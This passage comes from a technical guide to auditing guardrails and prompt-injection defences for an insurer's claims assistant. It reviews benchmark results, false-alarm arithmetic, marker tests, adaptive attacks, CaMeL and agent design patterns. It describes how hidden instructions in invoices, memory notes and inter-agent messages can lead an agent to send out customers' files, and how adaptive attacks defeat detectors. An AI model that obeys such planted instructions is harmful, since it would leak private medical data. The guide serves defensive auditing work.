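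The insurer shouldn't expect the same accuracy either. Of the 200 inputs, 150 were requests taken from public jailbreak collections and placed inside log entries, and the other 50 were disguised versions of such requests. Few resemble a polite instruction to forward a file. Ordinary log lines also rarely contain requests, while customers constantly make them in emails ("please send this to my broker"), so false alarms would probably be more common for the insurer.

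The researchers tried two ways to save time. When a small model decided which requests needed the full proxy, median latency fell to 0.18 seconds, but the detection rate dropped to 58.0%. Also sending the proxy the requests that the small model had cleared restored the rate to 95.0%, but required an average of 3.64 model calls per request instead of three. A pattern filter in front of the proxy worked better, catching all 50 disguised inputs without a false alarm or a model call and raising the overall detection rate from 94.5% to 95.0%. But the researchers had designed the filter to undo the same four disguises they had applied, and an attacker could use a different one.

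At 14.14 seconds each, the insurer's 5,000 daily emails would keep one such computer busy for almost 20 hours. A few more machines could handle that volume, but a chat customer would still wait 14 seconds for each answer, which is too long. Running the checks at the same time as the model shortens the wait. TrueFoundry's gateway starts the input checks and the model call together and cancels the call if a check blocks the input. In the claims assistant, the client would also have to hold every tool call until the check results arrived, or the file could be sent out before the guardrail blocked the input.

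False alarms accumulate too. If each of five checks wrongly flags 2% of harmless emails, and they do so independently, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

That is about 480 emails a day for the claims handlers to sort out, compared with 100 for a single check.

### What to inspect

The auditor should record the exact version of each guardrail in the live system and check its installation history. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the Guardrails AI package, 0.10.1, according to OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026). Researchers identified it within about two hours. An insurer that installed it before then and upgraded a week later would now have a clean version number but might still need to replace stolen passwords. Old versions are also common. More than half of recent NeMo Guardrails downloads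 counted by pepy.tech, which includes automated downloads, were of releases before 0.24.0, which lack the error-handling fixes.

Who will maintain the tool also matters. Harvey, a legal AI company, bought Guardrails AI in September and moved its team to Harvey's own products (Harvey, 2026). The owner of LLM Guard, another popular open-source library, archived it in July (Ben, *LLM Guard Is Archived*). The code still runs, but the upstream project will no longer be updated to detect new attacks.

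The auditor should read thresholds from the running service, since the file in the code repository may be out of date, and ask who chose each one and on what evidence. The auditor should also test language coverage separately. NVIDIA added multilingual safety models to NeMo Guardrails in version 0.20.0, along with a feature that detects the user's language and refuses in it. A fluent refusal in Polish shows that the language detector works, but not that the guardrail catches as many attacks in Polish as in English.

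An auditor can check which channels a guardrail covers by adding a harmless nonsense phrase to its block list and sending the phrase by every route on the data-flow diagram: the chat window, an email, a scanned attachment, a claim form's free-text box, a broker's upload and an old memory note. Each attempt should leave an entry in the guardrail's log. A missing entry means the route has no check or the text extraction garbled the phrase.

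The log should record which checks ran, their versions, scores and verdicts, and how long each took. It must record "passed" and "did not run" as separate entries. If the log stores the text of blocked emails, it also holds medical details and needs the same access limits as the claims database.

The ways around a guardrail are often inside the company. Ben points out that a guardrail library runs only where a developer has called it, so a new background job or a claims handler's search page can reach the model unchecked. His company, Grepture, sells the alternative, a gateway meant to scan all traffic between applications and the model. The argument is sound, but a gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it. A developer who has the model provider's access key can call the model directly, and the insurer's outgoing emails do not pass through the gateway either. The auditor can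 list everyone who holds the key and try to bypass the gateway from inside the company.

The auditor should find out who can change a guardrail's settings, including the wording of a judge's prompt, because rewording the prompt can weaken the guardrail as much as changing a threshold can. Before version 0.24.0, NeMo Guardrails let callers of its checking interface supply their own configuration, which could contain lenient rules. Callers now have to use a configuration that the server has already loaded. On an older version, the auditor can send a request with an empty set of rules and see whether the request passes.

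## Measuring whether a guardrail is good enough

After confirming that a guardrail runs on every channel, an auditor still has to find out how many attacks it catches and how many harmless messages it blocks. Published comparisons give a first estimate. In BELLS-O, one of the broadest, Waibl and colleagues ran the same tests on 33 guardrails and general-purpose models from 17 developers. None of the researchers works for a guardrail vendor.

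### What BELLS-O tested

The researchers measured detection rate, false-positive rate, time per request and cost. They report these separately because a combined score would hide which tool suits a given product.

Content moderation involves recognising harmful text. One dataset has 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories, including self-harm and cyberattacks, and 300 harmless requests. Another has 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless replies, each paired with the request it answers.

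To test jailbreak detection, the researchers started with 720 plain requests, 100 of them harmless. They disguised these with 13 techniques, including role-play and Base64, to produce 6,406 prompts. They made another 9,069 by layering disguises on eleven requests, and added two public collections. For prompt injection, they used two public datasets with a total of 462 attacks and 1,766 harmless prompts.

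The general models received the same short instruction for every task, which was to answer 1 if the text was harmful and 0 if it wasn't.

| Task | System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| | Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
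| Harmful replies | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 |
| | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 |
| | PIGuard | Specialised | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 |
| | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 |
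| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 |

Lakera Guard is a commercial service, while PIGuard is a free detector that a company can run on its own computers.

### Results by task

On content moderation, the best specialised tools matched the best general models, and chance could explain the differences. Speed is therefore the main reason to prefer a specialised tool. Some specialised tools perform poorly, though. Google's ShieldGemma-2B caught only 18.3% of harmful requests. Qwen3Guard's detection rate on requests falls from 94.9% to 82.3% if the client treats its middle label, "controversial", as safe. Treating that label as unsafe appears to have no downside in this test because the researchers left out borderline requests. An insurer would receive some, such as a claimant's detailed account of an assault.

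On jailbreaks, each of the five dedicated detectors wrongly flagged more than 25% of harmless prompts in jailbreak form, averaged across the datasets. Meta's two small Prompt Guard models averaged more than 25% only because of one dataset, in which every harmless prompt is a disguised version of the same sentence. The other three averaged more than 50%. General models did better, with a median false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for the dedicated detectors.

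How much this matters depends on what a buyer counts as harmless. Waibl and colleagues classify a message by its underlying request, so a gardening question counts as harmless even if it comes with an instruction to ignore all rules. That makes sense for a general chatbot, whose users may role-play for fun. The insurer might want such a message flagged, because few customers reporting damage would write that way.

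A newer general model isn't necessarily a better detector. GPT-5.4 caught fewer jailbreaks than GPT-5.2 (86.4% against 90.5%) but raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is the newest model in the comparison, so an insurer considering a later one would have to test it.

Prompt injection is the task closest to the insurer's main worry, and the two best dedicated detectors were well ahead of every general model. Part of that lead comes from the general models' instruction, which asked only about harm. A model could correctly answer "not harmful" to an order to forward a file and still be counted as missing the attack. The gap was much larger on one dataset, which mixes English and German and contains many attacks with fairly harmless aims. PIGuard caught 85.2% of the attacks in that dataset and GPT-5.2 caught 36.5%, compared with 99.0% and 96.0% in the other. An instruction that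 described injection might narrow the gap, but the researchers didn't test one.

BELLS-O doesn't cover attacks spread over several messages, guardrails that check an agent's tool calls, or traffic from a live product. The claims assistant holds conversations, calls tools and serves real customers, so the benchmark can help the insurer shortlist guardrails but can't replace the insurer's own test.

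### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-positive rate of 14.4% is a much bigger problem when attacks are rare, even with a detection rate of 95.6%. Suppose an application receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the guardrails perform as they did on the injection datasets.

| | Lakera Guard | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 100 × 95.6% ≈ 96 | 100 × 92.1% ≈ 92 |
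| Harmless requests flagged | 99,900 × 14.4% ≈ 14,386 | 99,900 × 0.3% ≈ 300 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.7% | 23.5% |

In general, if a share *a* of requests are attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *ad* ÷ (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

When attacks are rare, *f* affects the result far more than *d*. Even if Lakera Guard detected every attack, only 0.7% of its alarms would be correct. This effect is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. In the injection datasets, about one prompt in five is an attack, and roughly 65% of Lakera Guard's alarms were correct.

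Small errors in *f* also matter. The 95% interval for PIGuard's false-positive rate runs from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 100 to 500 false alarms a day.

The choice between PIGuard and Lakera Guard depends partly on how much a missed attack costs. At these rates, Lakera Guard catches 3.5 more attacks a day but raises about 14,086 more false alarms, or roughly 4,000 for each additional attack caught. If holding up a harmless email costs the insurer £1 in staff time, the extra detection is worth the money only when a missed attack costs more than about £4,000. A leaked medical file could easily cost that much, but the client's rule on addresses should stop most such leaks. The 3.5-point difference in detection was also not statistically significant in the researchers' test.

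How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what the application does next. If an alarm blocks the email, a customer with a valid claim waits. If it only switches off the message tool while the assistant drafts a reply for a handler to check, the insurer can tolerate many more false alarms. The auditor should therefore ask what happens after an alarm before deciding whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable.

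### Why benchmark rates may not carry over

The false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless text the tester chooses. Lakera Guard flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts in the injection datasets, 20.3% of the ordinary requests in the content-moderation set, and 81.9% of the harmless prompts written in jailbreak form. PIGuard's rate rose from 0.3% in the injection tests to 58.5% in the jailbreak tests. An insurer can't tell from these figures how often either tool would flag its own harmless email.

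The format of the insurer's messages could also raise the false-positive rate. Forms may reach the assistant as structured data, and PIGuard flagged all 100 harmless requests that the researchers had placed inside formats such as JSON and XML. Some of those prompts also contained fake policy rules, which may have triggered the flags, so the insurer should test ordinary forms before drawing conclusions.

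Detection could also be worse. When the researchers placed a harmful question among harmless questions and answers, PIGuard caught less than 7% of the attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because PIGuard is designed to detect injections and these were harmful requests. But a hidden instruction in an invoice is also surrounded by ordinary text, so the insurer should include long documents in its test.

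Excluding unusable answers can also make a rate look better than the service a customer would get. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b returned no usable verdict on 19.7% of the content-moderation requests. Its published rates leave those requests out, but the client in a live application would have to handle each one.

### The same results, two different choices

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compares guardrails for a programming tutor. The attackers are students who try to make the tutor write their homework. The test had 369 attacks and 111 legitimate questions, all synthetic, in English and Brazilian Portuguese.

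| Guardrail | Attacks that got through | Legitimate questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's own pipeline of rules | 46.3% | 0% | 0.0025 s |
| Prompt Guard, original threshold | 38.5% | 3.6% | 0.07 s |
| Prompt Guard, higher threshold | 40.7% | 0% | 0.07 s |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 16.2% | 1.5 s |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.4% | 0% | about 1.7 s |

Maiorano prefers the purpose-built pipeline because it answers almost instantly and blocked no legitimate questions. Students may stop asking if their honest questions are refused, whereas those who extract a solution mostly harm their own learning. On this view, it is acceptable for the first filter to miss nearly half the attacks.

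The insurer would choose differently, because a delay of 1.7 seconds makes no difference to an email and a stolen medical file is far worse than copied homework. NeMo Guardrails in its permissive setting stopped almost every attack without blocking a legitimate question. In its balanced setting, it cost $12.50 per 1,000 queries, or about $62.50 a day for the insurer's 5,000 emails. If the permissive setting costs about the same, the insurer could probably afford it.

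The case for the pipeline is weaker than it looks, even for the tutor, because Prompt Guard with the higher threshold let through fewer attacks, also blocked no legitimate questions, and added a delay that no student would notice. The zeros in the table don't show that false alarms never happen, since a true rate as high as 2.7% could plausibly produce none in 111 questions. The results for the alternative settings of Prompt Guard and NeMo Guardrails are also less reliable, because they come from trying several settings on the test questions themselves.

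Averages also concealed a gap between languages. The pipeline let through 25.1% of attacks in English and 73.5% in Portuguese.

None of the 171 attacks that passed the pipeline produced any homework. The model provider's own filter rejected 71, and the tutor's model refused or redirected the other 100. The pipeline's detection rate was only 54%, but the application's attack success rate was zero. The insurer can't count on these later defenses, because an order to forward a file looks like routine work.

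### When a second guardrail adds little

A company unhappy with one guardrail may add another. If the first misses a share *m*₁ of attacks and the second misses *m*₂, people often multiply the two. Two guardrails that each miss 20% would then miss only 4% together. This works only if their failures are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the full formula, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of misses:

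share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

With *ρ* = 0.6, the two guardrails together miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6% of attacks. With *ρ* = 1, they miss the same attacks, so the second adds only cost and possibly false alarms.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. These included an 8-billion-parameter guard model, a filter for unlikely strings of text, and two detectors that read the model's internal activity. The attack software targeted each safeguard specifically, searching for prompts that would get past it.

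Attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards, 3% with the guard model alone, and 2% with all seven safeguards. The difference between 3% and 2% is too small to distinguish from chance. Without safeguards, the model refused 8% of harmless prompts. The share that went unanswered was 26% with the guard model alone and rose to 83% with all seven safeguards. Some of that increase came from the safeguards interfering with one another, since 23 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by the full set but not by any single safeguard.

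The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone. None of the pairs included the guard model, and most of the safeguards in them blocked few or none of the attack prompts. The result therefore mainly shows that combining two ineffective safeguards doesn't produce an effective one. It doesn't establish whether adding a good second detector to a good first one would help.

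Attacks succeeded 57% of the time against six layers without the guard model, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. Testing each layer separately and counting only the requests that got past all six would have given a prediction of 47%. Layers therefore need testing together, in the order the application runs them.

Safeguards with different designs could still fail on the same requests. Within the experiment's precision, the correlations between safeguards were no higher than the correlation of 0.62 between repeated attacks on the unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get Vicuna to answer than others, whichever safeguard was present. This explained less of the overlap on Llama 2, which refused more readily. Both models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

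How well a single layer worked also depended on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of the first kind of attack and 19% of attacks in which another language model rewrote the prompts, even though the second kind had one-thirtieth of the search budget. The insurer's audit for prompt manipulation has to account for attackers who adapt in this way.

For the insurer, the client rule that restricts where files can go would probably add more to a classifier than a second classifier would, because wording that fools the classifier doesn't affect the rule. If the insurer wants a second classifier, the auditor can send the same attacks through both and count how many both miss. Suppose each misses 60 out of 300. If 12 of the misses overlap, the failures look independent. If 50 overlap, the second classifier catches only 10 attacks that the first misses.

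### Vendor tests and leaked test data

Many published guardrail comparisons come from companies or researchers who include their own tool. Waibl and colleagues point out that Guardrails AI publishes an index of 24 systems in which its own products lead most categories. A vendor chooses the test data, the competitors' settings and which results to publish, and each choice can favour its product even if every published figure is accurate.

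*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that compares each prompt with a growing collection of known jailbreaks. On one target model, it detected 93.9% of attacks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4, the strongest competitor. The developers ran the competitors at their default settings. Both the collection and the test draw on public jailbreaks, so a buyer would want proof that the collection didn't already contain the test prompts or close copies of them.

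The guardrail caught every example of two well-known jailbreaks with fixed wording, which Chang and colleagues attribute to its search for similar prompts. It caught only 70% to 77% of attacks from PAIR, a program that writes new prompts for each target. PAIR's attacks may simply be harder to catch, but they also better indicate how the guardrail would perform when an attacker writes a new prompt.

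Test data can skew results in subtler ways. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, far above the other systems. The researchers were suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. After they used software to rephrase those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They concluded that the small model had been detecting traces of the other model's writing style.

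BELLS-O may have a similar weakness in its injection results. The two datasets have been public since 2023 and 2024, and BELLS-O reports no check on whether any detector had trained on them. PIGuard's 92.1% could therefore include some attacks that were, in effect, in its training data. The insurer can avoid this by testing with its own emails, which no vendor has had. If the guardrail runs on a vendor's servers, the contract should bar the vendor from training on the test messages, or later tests may have the same flaw.

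### Setting a threshold on the insurer's own email

Suppose the insurer's handlers can check 30 wrongly held emails a day. With 5,000 emails a day, the false-positive rate must stay below 0.6%. The auditor can choose a threshold and test it as follows.

1. Collect 6,000 ordinary emails at random from several months, with their attachments. People should read any that the guardrail flags, since a real attack among them would otherwise count as a false alarm.
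2. Collect 600 attacks in the forms the insurer expects, such as invoices with hidden orders, false policy wordings and messages in each language its customers use. Past incidents and the red team's findings are good sources.
3. Divide both collections in half. All versions of one attack must go into the same half, or the test will reward the guardrail for recognising a prompt that helped to set its threshold.
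4. Run the first half and choose a threshold that leaves some room below the limit. One that flags 6 of the 3,000 ordinary emails gives a rate of 0.2%.
5. Fix the threshold, then run the second half once.

Step 4 includes a margin because a threshold rarely performs as well on new data as on the data used to set it. Maiorano set Prompt Guard's threshold to flag at most 1% of legitimate questions in one part of the data, but it flagged 3.6% in the other. The first part had only about 28 legitimate questions, too few to measure a rate of 1%. How often a detector blocks harmless text also depends on the kind of text. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their detectors to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. Adding this detector raised refusals from 8% to 26% on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

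Suppose the second half produces 9 false alarms in 3,000 emails and 240 detections in 300 attacks. The auditor should report each rate with an interval. The Wilson interval, which Waibl and colleagues use for their individual datasets, works well even when a rate is close to zero. For an observed rate *p* in *n* samples, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

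where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The false-positive rate is 0.3%, with an interval from 0.16% to 0.57%, or 8 to 28 emails a day. Even the upper end is within what the handlers can check. The detection rate is 80%, with an interval from 75% to 84%.

As with a scanner's prompts, the second interval is too narrow if many of the attacks are variations on a few ideas. In BELLS-O, 8,233 jailbreaks built from ten requests carried about as much information as 155 independent ones. The auditor can allow for this with a bootstrap that resamples ideas, each with all its variations, instead of single attacks.

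If the guardrail fails, the insurer might adjust the threshold and retest it on the same second half. After a few rounds, the threshold will be fitted to those emails, and the test will no longer predict how the guardrail handles new ones. Retesting on a fresh sample of recent email avoids this.

The insurer should repeat the test after any change to the guardrail, its threshold, the text extraction or the channels it covers, and at regular intervals even if nothing seems to have changed. Over about six months, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on ordinary requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. Waibl and colleagues think the most likely cause was a vendor update. GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by 4.3 points even though they had requested the same dated version, and they couldn't identify why.

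To compare two versions of a guardrail, the auditor should run both on the same attacks and look only at the attacks where the results differ. If the versions were equally good, these disagreements should split about evenly. When Waibl and colleagues compared two content filters this way, 34 harmful requests got past only the second filter and 12 got past only the first. A split that uneven would arise by chance about once in 500 comparisons of equally good filters, even though the two filters' overall detection rates, 94.9% and 92.9%, look almost the same.

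## Auditing for prompt manipulation

In the last example, the insurer's guardrail caught 240 of 300 test attacks, so 60 reached the model. An audit for prompt manipulation checks whether the model follows the instructions in attacks like these and how much harm could result. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. OWASP also recommends restricting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The auditor therefore has to test those restrictions as well as the model.

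### Planting harmless instructions in every channel

The auditor starts by listing every channel through which an outsider's text can enter the context window. The data-flow diagram already shows the chat window, emails, attachments, claim records, document store, memory and outside services. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) also counts error messages among the tool results that an attacker might control. For example, the lookup tool might reply "no claim found for" and then repeat what the customer typed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) adds file names, calendar invitations and prompts that a user has innocently copied from an attacker's website.

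The auditor then plants a harmless instruction, called a marker, in each channel. A good marker is an instruction to do something the assistant can attempt but would otherwise have no reason to do, such as look up an invented claim numbered TEST-0417. The log of tool calls then shows whether the model followed it. An instruction to include a code word in the reply is less reliable, because the assistant might quote the word while accurately summarising the invoice. Each channel needs its own claim number, because text from an email can be saved to memory and retrieved later, which could make the failure appear to come from another channel.

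For each channel, the tester can follow these steps in the safe copy:

1. Send the email or document without a marker and confirm that the assistant handles it normally.
2. Add the marker and send it by the usual route. An invoice should arrive as an attachment, because pasting its text into a prompt would skip the text extraction.
3. Check the recorded context window to see whether the marker arrived.
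4. Search the tool log for the lookup, including attempts that the client blocked.
5. Check whether the assistant still did what the customer asked.
6. Repeat with other wordings, then start a new conversation to see whether the marker survived in memory.

Suppose the tester sends 20 markers through each channel and four of the channels give these results:

| Channel | Markers that reached the model | Lookups attempted |
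|---|---|---|
| Email text | 20 | 1 |
| Scanned invoice | 6 | 3 |
| Claim form's free-text box | 20 | 0 |
| Old memory note | 20 | 5 |

Memory had the most successful attacks, with 5 compared with 3 for scanned invoices. Most of the faint text in the invoices was lost in extraction, but the model followed half of the invoice markers that reached it. If the insurer bought better extraction software, invoices could become the most dangerous of the four channels.

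Step 5 is needed because an assistant could avoid every attack by abandoning the customer's request. Anyone able to add text to a claim could then stop the insurer from handling it. He and colleagues therefore measure how often attacks succeed, how often the agent completes the user's task during an attack, and how often it completes ordinary tasks. They note that jailbreaks need different scoring because the user is the attacker and refusal is often the right response.

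To check for jailbreaks, the tester can try to make the assistant promise a payout or insult the insurer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a topic filter is easy to exploit if it gives one yes-or-no verdict per message, because a customer can put a forbidden request in the same message as a genuine question about a claim.

### Tracing what an obeyed instruction could reach

A marker shows that the model will follow a stranger's instruction, but it doesn't show what a harmful instruction could do, because looking up an invented claim does no damage. To assess that, the auditor can use the worst case David C describes, in which an attacker can do anything that direct access to the application's tools would allow.

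An auditor can test what would happen if the model obeyed every malicious instruction without running the model. In a test copy of the application, the auditor uses the assistant's own credentials to call each tool by hand, trying to fetch another customer's claim, send a file to an outside address and save a note to memory.

Some calls will succeed because the assistant needs them, so the auditor then follows the text they produce. For example, a false note on a claim record has no effect until a claims handler reads it or another agent acts on it. The auditor has to trace the note to that point, even if it passes into a system that another team runs.

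David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, so blocked tool calls could also reveal an attack early. The auditor can check whether anyone at the insurer noticed the failed lookups from the marker test. If nobody did, the insurer would probably miss a real attacker's early attempts too.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of markers can make a defence look better than it is. He et al. tested seven published defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as banking and travel booking while reading text that may contain hidden instructions. For each defence, they recorded the success rates of the best static and best adaptive attacks.

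Averaged across the defences, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, which did well on the fixed injection datasets in BELLS-O, was among the defences whose rates were low under static attacks but reached as much as 50% under adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences.

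The size of the increase is uncertain. The static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used a "vulnerable subset" of 40, chosen separately for each model because running every attack on every case would have taken too many resources. Part of the increase may come from those cases being easier to attack. With only 40 cases, a measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 35% to 65%. Both models are also much smaller than one the insurer would probably rent.

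He and colleagues' explanation for the failures is more useful to an auditor than the exact percentages. Most defences check whether text resembles an injection, but an attacker can keep changing the text. They therefore trained a model to check whether its next tool call follows from the user's request, which stays the same. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against the trained models, and the average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75%. These are the developers' own tests of their defence, and the insurer can't retrain a rented model. But an auditor can make the same check by reading the tool log. For example, the request "Has my claim been approved?" justifies looking up the claim but not sending the file to a new address.

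In another experiment, they added attacks written by an automated attacker to a model's training data. The model became better at resisting similar attacks, but the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. If the insurer fixes a problem that the markers found, the auditor should therefore retest with wordings that the developers haven't seen.

### Privileges and human approval

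The simplest way to limit what an attack can do if the assistant obeys it is to give the assistant only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege. OWASP recommends fewer tools, fewer functions in each tool and narrower permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions are authorised. The lookup tool therefore needs its own rule on whose claims it may fetch.

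Human approval can stop actions that permissions allow, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. At 30 seconds per message, checking 5,000 outgoing messages a day would take the insurer's handlers almost 42 hours. Exempting internal messages would reduce this work, but a hidden instruction could then make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a fraud warning.

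Even a careful handler could miss data hidden in invisible characters. The client can strip those characters before the handler reads the draft. To test the rest of the process, the auditor can get management's agreement to put 20 bad drafts into the approval queue, then count how many the handlers approve.

### CaMeL: separating planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models and tracks where each piece of data came from. Suppose a claims handler asks the assistant to send a customer a summary of the plumber's invoice. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

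1. A planning model receives the handler's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or documents. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, gets a summary and sends it to the customer's address on file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and stores it under a name such as "invoice", so the planning model never reads the contents.
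3. A second model reads the invoice and writes the summary. This "quarantined" model has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. It marks the summary as derived from the invoice.
5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks it against the insurer's policies. One policy might forbid sending anything to an address that came from an attachment.

White text in the invoice can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program before any model read the invoice. The text can still corrupt the summary, for example by inserting a fraudster's phone number. It can also influence choices the program already contains. If the program paid invoices under £500 automatically and sent larger ones to a handler, a false total of £499 would let a larger invoice bypass the handler.

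CaMeL's interpreter runs programs written in a restricted form of Python, which keeps some features that make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies this as a weakness and suggests a simpler language built for security.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tests CaMeL in systems where one agent assigns work to others. It uses a version of AgentDojo adapted for these systems, with 949 attacked tasks per model in each setup.

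| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks and could also have failed to carry out the attackers' instructions. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test couldn't show whether CaMeL made it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's 0% attack success rate as general robustness, because stronger adaptive attacks might succeed.

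CaMeL also lowered the agents' completion rate on a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results. If the insurer's completion rate fell by 13.4 points on its 5,000 daily emails, its staff would have to handle another 670 a day. The drop might be smaller, because the claims assistant has only a few tools and they rarely change.

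The researchers set no policies on where data could go, so these results measure only the benefit of fixing the plan in advance, not how well the data tracking in steps 4 and 5 works.

All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked a system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent's plan didn't change, but its program pasted the summary into a request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent then planned an extra email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

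Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but average task completion on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points. The insurer would have the same weakness if its claims assistant passed notes to a second agent that pays claims. An auditor can check for this by searching the code for places where one agent's output becomes part of another's instructions.

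### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one example of a broader approach, which is to ensure that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger a harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that follow this principle. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker could still do |
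|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading any documents | Change the contents of a message the plan already includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that document |
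| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before anything reads the documents, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query itself |

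The patterns protect against different attacks. Context minimisation is for cases where the user is the attacker, which planning in advance doesn't address because a malicious customer could ask for a malicious plan. The auditor should therefore check which text the insurer's chosen pattern treats as trusted. If the claims assistant treats the body of a customer's email as the user's request, a fraudster can dictate the plan by sending an email.

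### The Rule of Two and the insurer's email tool

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler check that an auditor can apply in a meeting. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
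- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The PCI Council's advice on card data uses a similar combination. If a job needs all three, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant could meet the rule by reading only emails from trusted senders, having no access to private data, or by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them.

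The first two options would make the claims assistant useless, since it must read strangers' emails and look up claims. The third is close to the insurer's existing rule that messages about a claim go only to the claimant's address on file. But property C also covers changing things, so the auditor has to check every tool that writes. Changing a customer's address breaks the rule, and so does saving text from an invoice to memory.

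The insurer could go further by combining the rule with two of the design patterns. Its email tool could work like this:

1. The client matches the sender's address to a customer and opens only that customer's claims. Someone who forges the address gains little, because replies go to the address on file.
2. A model with no tools reads the email and attachments and fills in a form. It chooses one of eight types of request and enters the invoice total and the date of the damage.
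3. The client rejects a type that isn't on the list, a total that isn't a number or a date that isn't a date.
4. The client follows steps that the developers wrote for that type of request. For a question about progress, it looks up the claim and fills in a standard reply.
5. If no type fits, the client sends the original email to a claims handler.

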